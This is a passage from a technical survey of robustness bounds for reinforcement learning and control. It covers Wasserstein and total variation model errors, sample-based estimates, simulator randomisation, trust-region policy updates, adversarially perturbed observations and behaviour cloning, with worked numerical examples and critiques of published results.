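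Beklaryan and colleagues tested the planner on a simulated vehicle in a roundabout and on a simulated Crazyflie, a very small drone, with 100 runs per setting. A radius of 9.4 cm gave the vehicle 1.88 m of extra clearance, and a radius of 1.5 mm gave the drone 3 cm. Mean costs include only runs without a collision.

| Planner | Vehicle: runs with a collision | Vehicle: mean cost | Vehicle: planning time | Drone: runs with a collision | Drone: mean cost |
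|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 100 | – | 18.9 ms | 100 | – |
| Limits estimated collision probability | 24 | 6.07 | 65.2 ms | 95 | 1,190 |
| Earlier CVaR planner | 52 | 6.66 | 18.8 ms | 47 | 1,301 |
| Earlier CVaR planner with the same extra clearance | 0 | 9.95 | 19.3 ms | 2 | 2,044 |
| New planner, radius zero | 67 | 6.81 | 18.7 ms | 37 | 1,410 |
| New planner, W1 ball | 0 | 7.29 | 19.2 ms | 1 | 1,721 |

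Planning for the worst case over the Wasserstein ball almost eliminated collisions and added little planning time, but it raised the cost by 7% for the vehicle and 22% for the drone. Most of the safety came from the extra clearance, since the earlier CVaR planner was nearly as safe with the same clearance, though its cost was higher.

In tests with real drones, the new planner collided in none of five flights with a Wasserstein radius of 8.5 mm and in three of five with a radius of zero. The 8.5 mm radius was more than five times the one chosen in simulation. The real drones disturbed each other's air, which the predictions ignored. Beklaryan and colleagues chose the simulation radii by trying a range of values and keeping one that balanced safety against cost. They claim no statistical guarantee, because choosing a radius this way does not ensure that the ball contains the true distribution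 of the obstacles' positions.

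## Estimating the distance from data and simulators

All the bounds so far depend on the distance between the model and the real system, which also sets the radius of the ball in a robust design. Nobody knows the true kernel, so an estimate of this distance has to come from recorded transitions or from simulators.

### Recorded outcomes

Suppose an engineer records where a cart lands after each of n identical pushes and uses the empirical distribution, which gives each recorded position probability 1/n, as the model. If the true distribution has a density, the total variation distance between the two is one for every n, because the cart lands exactly on a recorded position with probability one under the model and zero under the true distribution.

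The W1 distance does shrink with more recordings. The empirical cumulative probability at any position on the rail is the share of recordings up to that point, so its typical error after n recordings is proportional to 1/√n. W1 is the area between the two cumulative distribution functions, so it shrinks at the same rate. For Gaussian landing positions with a standard deviation of 1 cm, the average W1 error is about 1.3 mm after 100 recordings and 0.13 mm after 10,000. The cart from the third section covers half the remaining distance at each step. If it has this scatter everywhere and the rest of its model is exact, its Wasserstein bound averages 0.21 after 100 recordings, while its total variation bound is still 9, the largest gap possible.

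A robust design needs a radius that also covers unlucky samples. For positions on a segment of length D, the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality bounds the error of the empirical cumulative probabilities at all positions at once, so a W1 ball of radius 1.36D/√n contains the true distribution with probability at least 95%. For a 10 cm segment and 10,000 recordings, the radius is 1.4 mm. This is about ten times the average error above, because it holds for every distribution on the segment.

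The W1 error shrinks much more slowly in more than two dimensions. Zhou and colleagues use Fournier and Guillin's result that the average W1 error of n samples falls as n^(−1/d) for dimension d above 2, as n^(−1/2) log n for d = 2, and as n^(−1/2) for d = 1. These rates require that very large outcomes be rare. If only moments up to order q are finite, the error includes another term, n^(−(q−1)/q), which can be larger.

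The exponent 1/d comes from the empty space between samples. Take a uniform distribution on a cube with side 1, and measure distance by the largest difference in any coordinate. The points within r of a sample fill at most n(2r)^d of the cube, and all the remaining mass has to travel further than r. Adding this up over all r shows that W1 is at least

d / (2(d + 1)) × n^(−1/d),

even if the samples form a perfect grid.

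| Dimension d | 3 | 6 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewest samples for a W1 error of 0.05 | 420 | 400,000 | 380 billion |
| Increase in samples needed to halve the error | 8 times | 64 times | 4,096 times |

A drone has twelve state variables if we count its position, its orientation and the rates at which both change. Recording 380 billion samples at a thousand per second would take twelve years.

Sampling error also affects direct comparisons between a robot and its simulator. If an engineer records 100 real and 100 simulated landings, with a standard deviation of 1 cm, then even with a perfect simulator the W1 distance between the two samples averages 1.8 mm, and the total variation distance is one. A robot also rarely returns to exactly the same state, so the data usually contain only one outcome for each state and action. Estimating the kernel therefore requires combining data from different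 states, which requires an assumption about how those states are related.

### Smoothing and parametric models

An engineer can smooth the model by replacing each recorded outcome with a narrow Gaussian of width h, so that the model has a density too. The total variation distance then tends to zero if h shrinks as n grows, but slowly enough that the number of samples within h of a typical outcome keeps increasing. For a density with bounded second derivatives and light tails, smoothing causes an error proportional to h², and random variation causes one proportional to 1/√(nh^d). The best h balances the two and gives a rate of n^(−2/(d+4)). In twelve dimensions, halving the error takes 256 times as many samples. Smoothing does not help if the real system is deterministic, because the total variation distance then stays at one.

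If the distribution of part of the noise is known, the engineer can use the conversion from the fourth section to bound total variation using W1. Suppose the cart's landing position is the sum of a displacement by wind, which a sensor records, and independent Gaussian motor noise with a known standard deviation σ of 1 cm. A model that adds this noise to the recorded wind displacements has a total variation error of at most W1/(σ√(2π)), where W1 is the Wasserstein error in the wind distribution alone. If W1 is 0.13 mm, the total variation error is at most about 0.005.

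A parametric model assumes the shape of the distribution and estimates only a few parameters. If the landing positions are Gaussian, the errors in the estimated mean and standard deviation both shrink as 1/√n. Together they contribute at most about 0.6/√n to total variation on average, which is 0.06 for 100 recordings and 0.006 for 10,000. With γ = 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, the coupling bound is then 3.5 for 100 recordings and 0.5 for 10,000, out of a maximum of 9.

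If the assumed shape of the distribution is wrong, more data does not remove the error. Suppose the brake fails on one push in a hundred and the cart then lands 19 cm too far. A Gaussian fitted to the mean and variance has a standard deviation of 2.1 cm, compared with 1 cm without brake failures, and its total variation distance from the true distribution stays at about 0.35 however many pushes the engineer records.

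### A rate without the dimension

The W1 rate is slow because the estimate must be accurate for every Lipschitz function at once. A bound on the loss needs accuracy only for the value function, so it can avoid the slow rate. Zhou and colleagues show this for Yang's setting from the previous section, where the next state is f(x, u, w). The designer again knows f and has n recorded disturbances w, but computes the best policy for their empirical distribution, without a ball around it.

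Their first theorem combines the Wasserstein bound with the rates above, so the average loss falls as n^(−1/d) when the disturbance has more than two dimensions. The second gives a rate of n^(−1/2) in any dimension. It starts from the bound on the loss that uses the true optimal value function V⋆:

loss ≤ 2γ/(1 − γ)² × (largest error in the average of V⋆(f(x, u, w))),

where the error is the difference between the averages under the recorded and true disturbance distributions, and the largest is over all states x and actions u.

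For one state and action, the recorded average is a mean of n independent numbers, so its error shrinks as 1/√n whatever the dimension of w. Nearby state-action pairs give nearly the same average, so the proof can cover all pairs by checking a finite grid of them. This step requires bounded sets of states and actions, γK < 1 and a function f that is jointly Lipschitz in the state and action. Unlike the first theorem, it doesn't require f to be Lipschitz in the disturbance.

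The faster rate can still give a poor bound. With γ = 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, the values of V⋆ can have a standard deviation of up to 5, so the typical error at a single state and action can be 0.05 after 10,000 samples. Multiplying this error by the factor 2γ/(1 − γ)², which is 180, gives a bound of 9, while the largest possible loss is 10. The theorem also contains an unspecified constant. Zhou and colleagues' paper is purely theoretical and does not compute the bound for any real system.

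The proof requires V⋆ to be a fixed function. The model's value function V̂⋆ changes with the sample, so its average is no longer a mean of independent numbers. The third section's bound for long-run average reward involves V̂⋆, so the direct proof has to cover all Lipschitz functions on the state space, and it gives n^(−1/2) only for one-dimensional states. Whether this faster rate holds more generally for average reward is an open question. It does hold if the disturbance distribution belongs to a regular parametric family, because the W1 error then shrinks as n^(−1/2).

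Zhou and colleagues also treat the case where both the dynamics and the noise are unknown. The next state is r(x, u) plus noise, projected if necessary to keep it inside the state space. The designer first estimates r from unprojected observations, then uses the differences between observed and predicted outcomes as noise samples. The bound on the loss keeps its n^(−1/2) term and gains a term proportional to the largest error in the estimate of r. For a one-dimensional linear system estimated by least squares, this error also shrinks as n^(−1/2). If r is a general one-dimensional function with a Lipschitz first derivative, the rate is (log n/n)^(2/5), so halving the error takes nearly six times as much data instead of four times as much.

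### Learning the whole kernel on a grid

If the designer doesn't know the form of the dynamics, one option is to divide the state space into M cells, as in the third section, and count transitions between them. Zhou and colleagues prove that the average discounted loss is then at most a constant times

δ + √( log(MA) / N₀ ),

where δ is the width of the widest cell, A is the number of actions and N₀ is the number of samples for each cell and action. The first term is the error of the grid and the second is the error of the counts. With a fixed grid, more data removes only the second.

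This version requires a simulator that can start in any cell. With data from one long run, the designer has to wait for the system to visit each cell. If κ is the smallest long-run share of time spent on any cell-action pair, the second term becomes (1/κ)√(log(MA)/N) for a run of N steps, plus a term that shrinks exponentially with N. The run must try every action in every cell, and the effect of its starting state must fade quickly. Otherwise the designer has the same problem as a robust learner under support shift, since the data contain nothing about the missing states.

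To halve the loss in d dimensions, the designer needs cells half as wide, and so 2^d times as many. Zhou and colleagues choose the amount of data so that the two errors are equal. Halving the loss then multiplies the data needed, up to logarithmic factors, by 2^(d+2) with a restartable simulator and by 2^(2d+2) with a single run that visits all cells about equally often. These factors are 16 and 64 for a cart with position and velocity, and about 16,000 and 67 million for a system with twelve variables. The dimension matters again because the grid has to describe the kernel everywhere, whereas a designer who knows f can use each recorded disturbance at every state.

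### The spread of randomised simulators

Before a robot's first run, there may be no real data. Engineers then often vary the simulator's masses, friction and motor strengths at random and train one policy on all the variants, a method called domain randomisation. *SPiDR* (As, Qu and colleagues, 2025) uses the spread of the variants' predictions to estimate how wrong the simulator might be. It maximises reward while keeping a discounted safety cost below a limit. This cost might count the steps on which a joint is close to the end of its range.

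The theory starts from the Wasserstein bound on the fixed-policy gap, applied to the safety cost:

real cost ≤ average simulated cost + γL_C/(1 − γ) × (average W1 error).

L_C is the Lipschitz constant of the cost's value function on the real system. The average error covers only the states and actions that the policy visits in the simulators, so the policy can reduce it by avoiding places where the simulators are unreliable. The method therefore adds a penalty to the cost at each step of γL_C/(1 − γ) times the largest W1 error of any variant for that state and action. A policy that meets the limit with this penalty in simulation also meets it on the real system. A penalty of γL_C times the error would be enough, because the sum over time already contributes the factor 1/(1 − γ).

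An example in the same paper shows that randomisation alone does not give this guarantee. In every simulator, the action with the higher reward leads to a costly state with probability 1/2 + ε, which is just within the limit. In the real system, the probability is 1/2 + 2ε. Every simulator is within ε of the real system in W1, but the trained policy chooses the higher-reward action and exceeds the limit there, however small ε is.

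Computing the exact penalty would require real data, so As and colleagues replace it with λv. Here v is the variance of the next states that n random variants predict, summed over the state variables, and λ is a weight. They prove that, with a chosen probability,

largest W1 error ≤ C₁v + C₂ε + √(C₃/n) + C₄/n,

under three assumptions:

- The Kullback–Leibler divergence from the mixture of all variants is at most ε, both for the real system and for each variant.
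- The state space has a finite diameter.
- The average distance of the predicted next states from their mean is at least some c > 0.

The proof uses independent draws of a real and a simulated outcome. The distance between them is at most the sum of their distances from the mean prediction. By the first assumption, the mixture of variants can replace the real system with an error that depends on ε, and the n sampled variants can then replace the mixture. This leaves an average distance from the mean. Because this average is at least c, it is at most its square divided by c. The square is at most v, so the average is at most v/c. The constant C₁ is 2/c.

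Most of the information about the real system comes from the first assumption. If every variant leaves out the same loose cable, the predictions can agree closely and all be wrong. The assumption rules this out by requiring the real system to be close to the mixture. The assumption fails for a deterministic simulator with continuously varying friction, where the divergence is infinite because each variant predicts a single point while the mixture spreads over a range. The spread can also be too large. If the real system is noisy and every variant models it perfectly, the W1 error is zero but v includes all the noise.

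The theorem's bound is also too loose to be useful for ensembles of practical size. With the constants in the proof, the term √(C₃/n) is at least 2√(2 ln(1/α)/n) times the diameter of the state space, where α is the allowed error probability. For α = 5% and eight variants, this is 1.7 diameters, although no W1 distance can exceed one diameter. Reducing it to 1% of the diameter would take at least 240,000 variants. The full term also grows with the number of states, so the theorem does not cover a robot's continuous state space unless the designer divides it into cells.

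### Safety tests on two robots

In practice, As and colleagues tune λ. They choose a range in which the penalty is about as large as the cost, then start with the largest value on the real robot and lower it until the measured cost is close to the limit. They never computed L_C, ε, c or the W1 error on the real robots. The method they tested therefore uses the spread as a training signal, and the guarantee they proved applies to a penalty that nobody has calculated.

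It worked well as a training signal. The team trained policies in simulation and ran them on a remote-controlled race car and a four-legged robot, the Unitree Go1, with five trials per policy on the car and ten on the Go1. Both robots stayed within their cost limits with policies trained using the penalty, but clearly exceeded them with policies trained using ordinary domain randomisation, even though those policies had met the limits in simulation. On the car, the penalised policy also earned more reward, because it drove more slowly and overshot the target less. On the Go1, it followed all its commands without falling. RAMU, an earlier robust method, did so in about 12% of trials, but RAMU had trained on a single simulator without randomisation.

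Two simpler remedies did not make the car safe. Setting the cost limit to zero during training reduced the real cost, but not enough, partly because the algorithm could not find a policy that met the stricter limit. In a simulated test, widening the range of throttle settings from 0.4–0.6 to 0.1–0.9 did not help either.

The team measured the gap between training and test costs on six simulated tasks. The average penalty λv was larger than this gap on all six, though only just for a walking humanoid. This result supports using the penalty on those tasks, with weights tuned for them, but it does not measure W1. The team also varied the number of simulators on three tasks, and using eight or more kept the cost within its limit on all three.

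### Mixing physics engines

Randomising the parameters of one simulator does not change how its physics engine calculates contacts or advances time. In *PolySim*, Lei, Zhou and colleagues (2025) train a humanoid robot's policy in several engines at once so that it does not rely on the errors of any one of them. They model the engines as a mixture that draws the next state from engine i with probability wᵢ. The Wasserstein bound on the fixed-policy gap then applies, with L_V as the Lipschitz constant of the policy's value function on the real system and the largest W1 distance between the mixture and reality as the model error. If some mixture is strictly closer to reality than every single engine, its bound is smaller than any single engine's.

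Whether such a mixture exists depends on where the engines are wrong. Suppose a real cart always stops at 10 mm, while one engine predicts 9 mm and the other 11 mm. Each engine has a W1 error of 1 mm, and so does every mixture of the two, because all the probability must move 1 mm. If the real system is deterministic, a mixture's W1 error at any one state is the weighted average of the engines' errors there, so it cannot be lower than the best engine's error. But a mixture can reduce the largest error over all states. If one engine is wrong by 2 mm on ice and exact on carpet, and the other is wrong by 2 mm on carpet and exact on ice, an equal mixture is wrong by 1 mm on both. Opposite errors cancel fully only in the value-specific discrepancy. For example, if the value changes linearly between 9 and 11 mm, an equal mixture of the first pair of engines predicts the correct expected value.

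Lei and colleagues also state that the gap itself, not only its upper bound, is smaller for the mixture, assuming that some policy in the best single engine comes arbitrarily close to the bound. Most systems do not meet this condition, since an engine can have a large W1 error that barely affects the value. The theorem also uses a mixture that selects an engine anew at every step with the best weights, whereas PolySim trains in parallel environments that each use one engine, and it has no real data for choosing the weights.

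The experiments covered 14 motions. The policies were trained in combinations of three engines, IsaacGym, IsaacSim and Genesis, and tested in MuJoCo, which was not used in training. A run failed if the average position error of the robot's body parts exceeded half a metre at any point.

| Training engines | Success in MuJoCo |
|---|---|
| IsaacSim | 3.6% |
| Genesis | 12.1% |
| IsaacGym | 50.0% |
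| IsaacSim and Genesis | 10.0% |
| All three | 56.4% |

Lei and colleagues highlight the gain of 52.8 percentage points over IsaacSim alone. The gain over IsaacGym alone is only 6.4 points, and training on IsaacSim and Genesis together did slightly worse than training on Genesis alone. Combining engines helped more in other tests. When IsaacGym was the unseen engine, success rose from 4.3% with Genesis alone and 14.3% with IsaacSim alone to 40% with both. Training with all three engines took 5.0 seconds per iteration, compared with 4.7 for the slowest engine alone.

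Policies trained in several engines with parameter randomisation also ran successfully on a real Unitree G1 humanoid, but Lei and colleagues report no success rates or tracking errors for these runs. The results show that training in more engines can help a policy transfer, but they do not test the bound, because the researchers did not measure the W1 distance or L_V, either on the robot or between engines.

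### Fitting a simulator to real data

Offline domain randomisation uses recordings from the real system to fit a distribution over the simulator's parameters, such as a Gaussian over friction and mass, and then trains the policy on simulators drawn from that distribution. *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization* (Fickinger, Bendahi and Russell, 2025) analyses the maximum-likelihood version, which fits the distribution that makes the recorded transitions most probable.

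They prove that, as the data grow, the fitted distribution converges to a single point at the true parameters. The proof assumes that the transitions are independent and that some setting of the simulator reproduces the real system exactly. It also assumes that no other distribution over parameters fits equally well, and that every candidate gives each recorded transition at least some minimum probability density. The parameters must lie in a bounded range, and the density of the next state must be bounded and change continuously with them. A deterministic simulator with continuously varying predictions fails this last condition because its next state has no density.

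Here too, a parametric model makes total variation converge. If the parameters converge, so does the density of the next state at every point. By Scheffé's theorem, the total variation distance then tends to zero for each state and action. But convergence alone gives no rate, so a designer can't calculate an ε for the simulation lemma from the number of recordings.

If no setting of the simulator matches the real system, some error remains however much data is used. With enough data, maximum likelihood approaches the smallest average Kullback–Leibler divergence from the real system that the simulator family allows. By Pinsker's inequality, total variation is at most the square root of half the divergence, and the same holds for the averages. A remaining divergence of 0.02 allows an average total variation of up to 0.1. For γ = 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, the averaged simulation lemma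 from the second section then gives a bound of 9, even if the data match the states that the policy visits. This bound is nearly vacuous because discounted returns lie between 0 and 10. If the policy visits other states, the data do not limit the error there.

The fit does not measure this remaining divergence either, because the average log-likelihood equals minus the sum of the divergence and the entropy of the real transitions, a measure of how random they are. A low likelihood can therefore mean a poor simulator or a very noisy robot. Fickinger and colleagues prove convergence under their assumptions, but their proof does not require calculating a performance bound for a real robot.

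### Matching one variable at a time

Another way to adapt a simulator is to match the distribution of its outcomes to that of the recorded ones. Estimating W1 between distributions of complete states takes a lot of computation and, in high dimensions, a lot of data. One shortcut is to compare the distribution of each state variable separately, for example the angle of each joint. With n real and n simulated values, one-dimensional W1 is the average absolute difference between values of the same rank in the two sorted lists, and its sampling error shrinks as 1/√n if extreme values are rare.

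This shortcut ignores how the variables move together. Suppose a robot's two feet each land 1 mm too far forward or 1 mm too far back, with equal probability. On the real robot both feet err in the same direction, and in the simulator they err in opposite directions. Each foot's error has the same distribution in both cases, so the matching error is zero. But the spacing between the feet, which is always correct on the real robot, is off by 2 mm in the simulator. If the state metric adds the differences for the two feet, the true W1 distance is 2 mm.

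Pooling data from a whole run can also hide errors in the dynamics. Suppose a joint starts at −1 or 1 degree with equal probability. On the real robot it switches sides at every step, while in the simulator it stays still. The pooled distributions are identical, but each next-state prediction is wrong by 2 degrees. A robustness bound needs the distance between complete next states after the same state and action, so a small matching error for separate or pooled variables cannot replace Δ, even if reducing that error helps train a better policy.

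## Distances between policies, and noisy or altered observations

The previous sections compared two transition kernels under one policy. A closed loop also changes when the machine stays the same but its policy changes, or when something alters the policy's sensor readings. The machine then gets different actions in the same state, so a robustness bound needs a distance between two action distributions.

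Suppose that in every state the total variation distance between two policies' actions is at most α. A coupling can make both policies choose the same action with probability at least 1 − α, and the same action in the same state leads to the same next-state distribution. The two closed-loop kernels are therefore also within α of each other, and the coupling argument from the second section applies. If the reward lies between 0 and R and may depend on the action, the values of the two policies differ by at most

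αR / ((1 − γ)(1 − γ(1 − α))).

For γ = 0.9, R = 1 and α = 0.01, this is 0.92 out of a possible 10.

### The trust-region bound

A program that improves a policy in steps has to predict how well a new policy will do from data the old policy collected. *Trust Region Policy Optimization* (Schulman, Levine and colleagues, 2015) bounds the error of this prediction. It extends a 2002 result by Kakade and Langford from mixtures of two policies to all stochastic policies.

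The prediction uses the advantage of an action, which is the value gained by taking that action once and then following the old policy, compared with following the old policy throughout. The new policy's return equals the old return plus the expected discounted sum of the advantages along the new policy's own runs. The program doesn't know which states those runs will visit, so it averages the advantages over the states that the old policy visited. If L is the resulting prediction and A_max the largest absolute advantage, the new policy's real return η satisfies

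η ≥ L − 4γA_max α² / (1 − γ)².

The penalty contains α squared because the prediction is wrong only if the new policy reaches different states from the old one, and its average advantage in those states is small. By step t, the two policies have reached different states with probability at most tα. The old policy's average advantage is zero in every state, and the new policy moves at most α of the probability between actions, so its average advantage lies between −2αA_max and 2αA_max. The prediction error at step t is therefore at most 4αA_max × tα, and the penalty is the discounted sum of these bounds.

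For a small enough change, a gain proportional to α outweighs a penalty proportional to α². The predicted gain is at most 2αA_max/(1 − γ), so for γ = 0.99 the penalty cancels it once α exceeds 0.005. At this γ, the bound can guarantee an improvement only if the new policy differs from the old one in fewer than about one decision in 200.

Schulman and colleagues note that this penalty would make the steps very small in practice, so their algorithm, TRPO, instead limits the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the policies, averaged over the visited states. A small divergence in a state implies a small total variation there, but a limit on the average allows large changes in some states. As Zhu and colleagues point out, the algorithm therefore loses the guarantee that every update improves the policy.

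Researchers still use the total variation bound to train language models. *Generalized Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) starts from it to give a common account of these training methods, and *Learning Perturbation Robust Policies for LLM Agents with Stable Optimization* (2026) applies it to agents that must withstand disturbances. *Fibration Policy Optimization* (2026) goes back to total variation from Kullback–Leibler divergence because the proof produces total variation directly. Total variation suits language models because they sample from a finite vocabulary and a small update changes the probabilities only slightly.

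### Deterministic policies and Wasserstein updates

A deterministic policy puts all its probability on one action in each state. If two such policies push a cart distances that differ by one millimetre, the total variation between their actions is one and the Kullback–Leibler divergence is infinite. With α = 1, the trust-region penalty exceeds any possible gain for every γ above 0.2, so the bound cannot guarantee that any change to a deterministic policy will improve it.

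W1 between two deterministic policies is the distance between their actions. If the machine is exact but the policy pushes one millimetre too far, the closed loop is the same as for the cart in the third section, so W1 again bounds the change in value by 0.164, and total variation bounds it by 9.

Saleh, Ghaffari and colleagues (2022), in *Truly Deterministic Policy Optimization*, use this property to improve deterministic policies. They assume that changing the actions by at most δ moves the next-state distribution by at most L_a·δ, and that the closed loop stretches distances between state distributions by a bounded factor. If this factor is a constant K with γK < 1, the recursion from the third section shows that the discounted distributions of visited states are at most

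γL_a δ / (1 − γK)

apart in W1. For the cart, this is 1.6 mm. Saleh and colleagues allow the factor to vary from step to step, under a more general stability condition.

Their lower bound on the new return again subtracts a penalty from the prediction. One part of the penalty is proportional to the largest squared distance between the old and new actions, and the other to the largest squared change in the policy's sensitivity, meaning how sharply its action responds to the state. Sensitivity matters because the Wasserstein argument multiplies the shift in visited states by the steepness of the new policy's advantage. That advantage can be steep if the gap between the two policies' actions changes sharply between neighbouring states.

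Saleh and colleagues note that, for two Gaussian policies with the same standard deviation σ, the Kullback–Leibler divergence equals the squared Wasserstein distance divided by 2σ². The two penalties therefore differ only by a constant factor for such policies, but the Wasserstein penalty stays finite when σ is zero.

Like TRPO, the practical algorithm replaces the largest distances with averages, so the guarantee does not apply to it. The algorithm estimates advantages by returning a simulator to an earlier state, changing one action and then following the policy for the rest of the run. These estimates can be exact when both the policy and the dynamics are deterministic. Saleh and colleagues tested the method on two tasks of their own design. In one, a pendulum has to swing with a given frequency, amplitude and offset, and the other lasts 8,000 steps. The method significantly outperformed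 four standard methods, all of which explore by adding noise to their actions. Both tasks are particularly hard for methods that explore this way, so the results are weaker evidence about ordinary control problems.

Terpin, Lanzetti and colleagues (2022), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization with Optimal Transport Discrepancies*, limit the average cost of moving the old actions to the new ones. The best update then depends on a single price λ, as nature's best move does in a Wasserstein ball. It replaces each old action a with the action a′ that maximises

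(advantage of a′) − λ × (cost of moving from a to a′).

Suppose the transport cost is the squared distance and the advantage rises with slope g near the old action. The action then moves by g/(2λ), so the policy changes most in the states where the advantage rises most steeply. This solution also covers deterministic policies, but the implemented algorithm uses gradient steps to train a Gaussian policy with a fixed variance. Terpin and colleagues report that the algorithm can outperform leading methods.

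Zhu and colleagues describe how this work has developed. Song and co-authors (2023) prove that their Wasserstein updates never lower the return if the advantages are exact. If the estimated advantages are wrong by up to e, an update can lower the return by at most 2e/(1 − γ), so for γ = 0.99 an error of 0.01 in the advantages could lower the return by up to 2. Pfau and co-authors (2025) derive an update from Wasserstein geometry, but their implementation limits its size with Kullback–Leibler divergence. Na and co-authors (2026) apply a Wasserstein penalty to language models to keep a model's output close in meaning to a reference model's. Total variation ignores similarity in meaning, so it would treat a synonym as no closer to the original word than an unrelated word.

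### Altered observations

*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) considers an adversary that changes the policy's observations. In each state s, the adversary may give the policy any state ŝ from an allowed set, such as all readings within the sensor's error, but the machine still moves from the true state s.

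With a fixed adversary, the policy acts like a different policy with correct readings, so the bound at the start of this section applies. Here α is the largest total variation distance between the actions the policy chooses on a true state and on an allowed altered one. Zhang and colleagues give a simpler bound on the loss that is proportional to α. For rewards between 0 and R, it is

αR / (1 − γ)².

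Their published constant is 9 per cent smaller than this for γ = 0.9, because one of its terms lacks a factor of 1/(1 − γ).

The bound suits stochastic policies because their probabilities can change gradually with the reading. In an example with three states, two actions and γ = 0.99, Zhang and colleagues let the adversary show the policy any state. The policy that is best with correct readings earns 100 from every state, but under attack it always picks the wrong action and earns nothing. A policy that picks either action with probability one half, whatever it sees, has α = 0 and earns 50 with or without the attack. Under attack, no deterministic policy earns at least 50 from every starting state. A small α does not make a policy good, however, since the random policy earns only half of what the best policy earns with correct readings.

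For a deterministic policy, α is zero if no allowed reading changes any action, and one otherwise. The bound therefore either proves that the attack has no effect or is vacuous. With a few discrete actions, such as the buttons of a video game, the proof can succeed if the preferred action scores far above the others. With continuous actions, almost any change in the reading changes the action slightly, which is enough to make α one.

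Zhang and colleagues handle continuous actions by adding Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to the policy's output. If the policy has Lipschitz constant L_π and the reading is off by at most e, the action shifts by at most L_π·e. By the smoothing inequality in the fourth section, α is then at most

L_π e / (σ√(2π)).

*Mitigating Adversarial Perturbations for Deep Reinforcement Learning via Vector Quantization* (2024) makes the same argument using Kullback–Leibler divergence, which gives L_π·e/(2σ), about a quarter larger. Either way, the guarantee covers only the noisy policy, and the noise may reduce its reward.

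A Lipschitz policy also allows a Wasserstein bound without noise. Suppose the cart's sensor is wrong by up to one millimetre and its policy moves it half the measured distance. The push is then wrong by at most half a millimetre, and the bound on the loss is 0.08, half the earlier 0.164. The bound holds even if the false readings jump from one position to the next, because it uses K only for the undisturbed closed loop. Adding one centimetre of noise to the push reduces the total variation bound from 9 to 1.5.

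In training, Zhang and colleagues penalise the policy for how much its actions can change across the allowed readings. They applied the penalty to PPO, a widely used successor of TRPO, on three simulated walking robots. The table gives average rewards for one of their two ways of computing the penalty, without an attack and under the most damaging of five attacks.

| Robot | PPO, no attack | PPO, attacked | With penalty, no attack | With penalty, attacked |
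|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,168 | 734 | 3,523 | 1,403 |
| Walker2d | 4,620 | 914 | 4,912 | 2,468 |
| Humanoid | 5,271 | 884 | 6,624 | 6,074 |

The penalty helped on all three robots, and on Humanoid it also clearly raised the reward when there was no attack. Simply training on attacked readings worked badly, with Humanoid earning at most 234 even without an attack. In the video game Pong, changing each pixel by at most 1/255 of its range cut a standard program's score from 21, the highest possible, to −21, the lowest. A program trained with a similar penalty kept its score of 21. These results are for particular attacks, and a stronger attack could do more damage. They support the penalty as a training method but don't show that the bound is close to the actual loss.

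*Pruning Cannot Hurt Robustness* (2025) studies policies with some network weights removed. It also measures their exposure to altered observations by the largest total variation distance over the allowed observations in each state.

### Partly observed systems

A controller with an incomplete or noisy sensor has to infer the state. The sensor's observation kernel is the probability distribution of its reading, given the state. The controller can use its readings and past actions to compute a belief, which is the probability of each possible state. This belief can serve as the state of an ordinary Markov decision process. A model can be wrong about the transition kernel, the observation kernel or both.

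An observation kernel can have a small Wasserstein error even when it is badly wrong about how much information the sensor provides. Suppose a cart stands at one of two stations, and its sensor returns 0 volts at the left one and 0.001 volts at the right one, so the reading identifies the station exactly. A model that assumes 0 volts at both has a W1 error of at most 0.001 volts, but the optimal policy for that model ignores the sensor. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior probability of each state by the likelihood of the exact reading in that state, so the belief depends on how the likelihoods compare, however close the possible readings are to each other. Total variation compares probabilities directly, so the model's total variation error at the right station is one.

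Demirci, Kara and Yüksel (2025), in *Sensitivity of Filter Kernels and Robustness Bounds*, therefore measure errors in the observation kernel in total variation. They can use W1 for the transition kernel if the sensor is noisy enough that nearby states produce similar distributions of readings. Let L_O be the largest total variation between the reading distributions of two states, per unit of distance between the states. A transition error of Δ in W1 then changes the distribution of readings by at most L_O·Δ in total variation. This gives an explicit bound for the convergence result of Kara and Yüksel for noisy sensors, described in the fourth section.

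If we scale distances so that the state space has diameter 1, and write ε_O for the total variation error of the observation kernel, their bound on the loss of the model-optimal policy is

10γL_r / ((1 − γ)²(1 − γK_b)) × (L_O Δ + ε_O).

K_b is the Lipschitz constant of the transition kernel for beliefs. For γ = 0.9, L_r = 1 and K_b = 0.5, the factor in front of the last bracket is about 1,640. Guaranteeing a loss of at most 1 out of a possible 10 therefore requires the combined error in the bracket to be below about 0.0006. If the model's value function is also Lipschitz, a sharper version of the bound removes one factor of 1/(1 − γ) and extends to long-run average cost.

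Requiring K_b to be below 1 is also restrictive. One condition that Demirci and colleagues use gives K_b = K(1 + 3L_O), where K is the Lipschitz constant of the ordinary transition kernel. With K = 0.5, L_O must be below 1/3, so even states at opposite ends of the space must produce readings that overlap by more than two thirds. For a position sensor with Gaussian noise, the noise would need a standard deviation of about 1.2 times the length of the rail. Another of their conditions relies on noisy dynamics instead of a noisy sensor.

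The same theory covers rounded sensor readings. The total variation between a rounded reading and the continuous original is one, but a controller learns just as much from the rounded reading as from a random point in the same grid cell. That point has a density, and if the original density is Lipschitz in the reading, the total variation between the random point and the original reading is at most proportional to the cell width. Demirci and colleagues combine this with a grid on the state space, which gives a finite model whose error bound shrinks to zero as both grids become finer.

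### Adding noise to demonstrations

Behaviour cloning trains a policy to copy recorded demonstrations. If the demonstrator sometimes passes an obstacle on the left and sometimes on the right, the policy's choice of side may switch abruptly between neighbouring positions, in which case the policy has no finite Lipschitz constant. A policy that averaged the two routes would hit the obstacle.

In *Provable Guarantees for Generative Behavior Cloning*, Block, Jadbabaie and colleagues (2023) solve this by adding Gaussian noise to the state before passing it to the policy. By the smoothing inequality, the noisy versions of two nearby states are close in total variation. The distributions of the policy's choices are at least as close, even if the policy is discontinuous. The probability of going left therefore changes gradually with the position, although each choice is still either left or right.

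Researchers already commonly added noise to the recorded states during training while leaving the recorded actions unchanged. Block and colleagues also add noise when the robot runs, so that the policy receives the same kind of input it was trained on. Their policy chooses short sequences of simple feedback controllers instead of raw actions, and each controller steers the robot back towards a demonstrated path. While the robot stays close to the demonstrator's path, total variation continuity makes the robot and the demonstrator likely to choose the same sequence of controllers, which then keeps them close.

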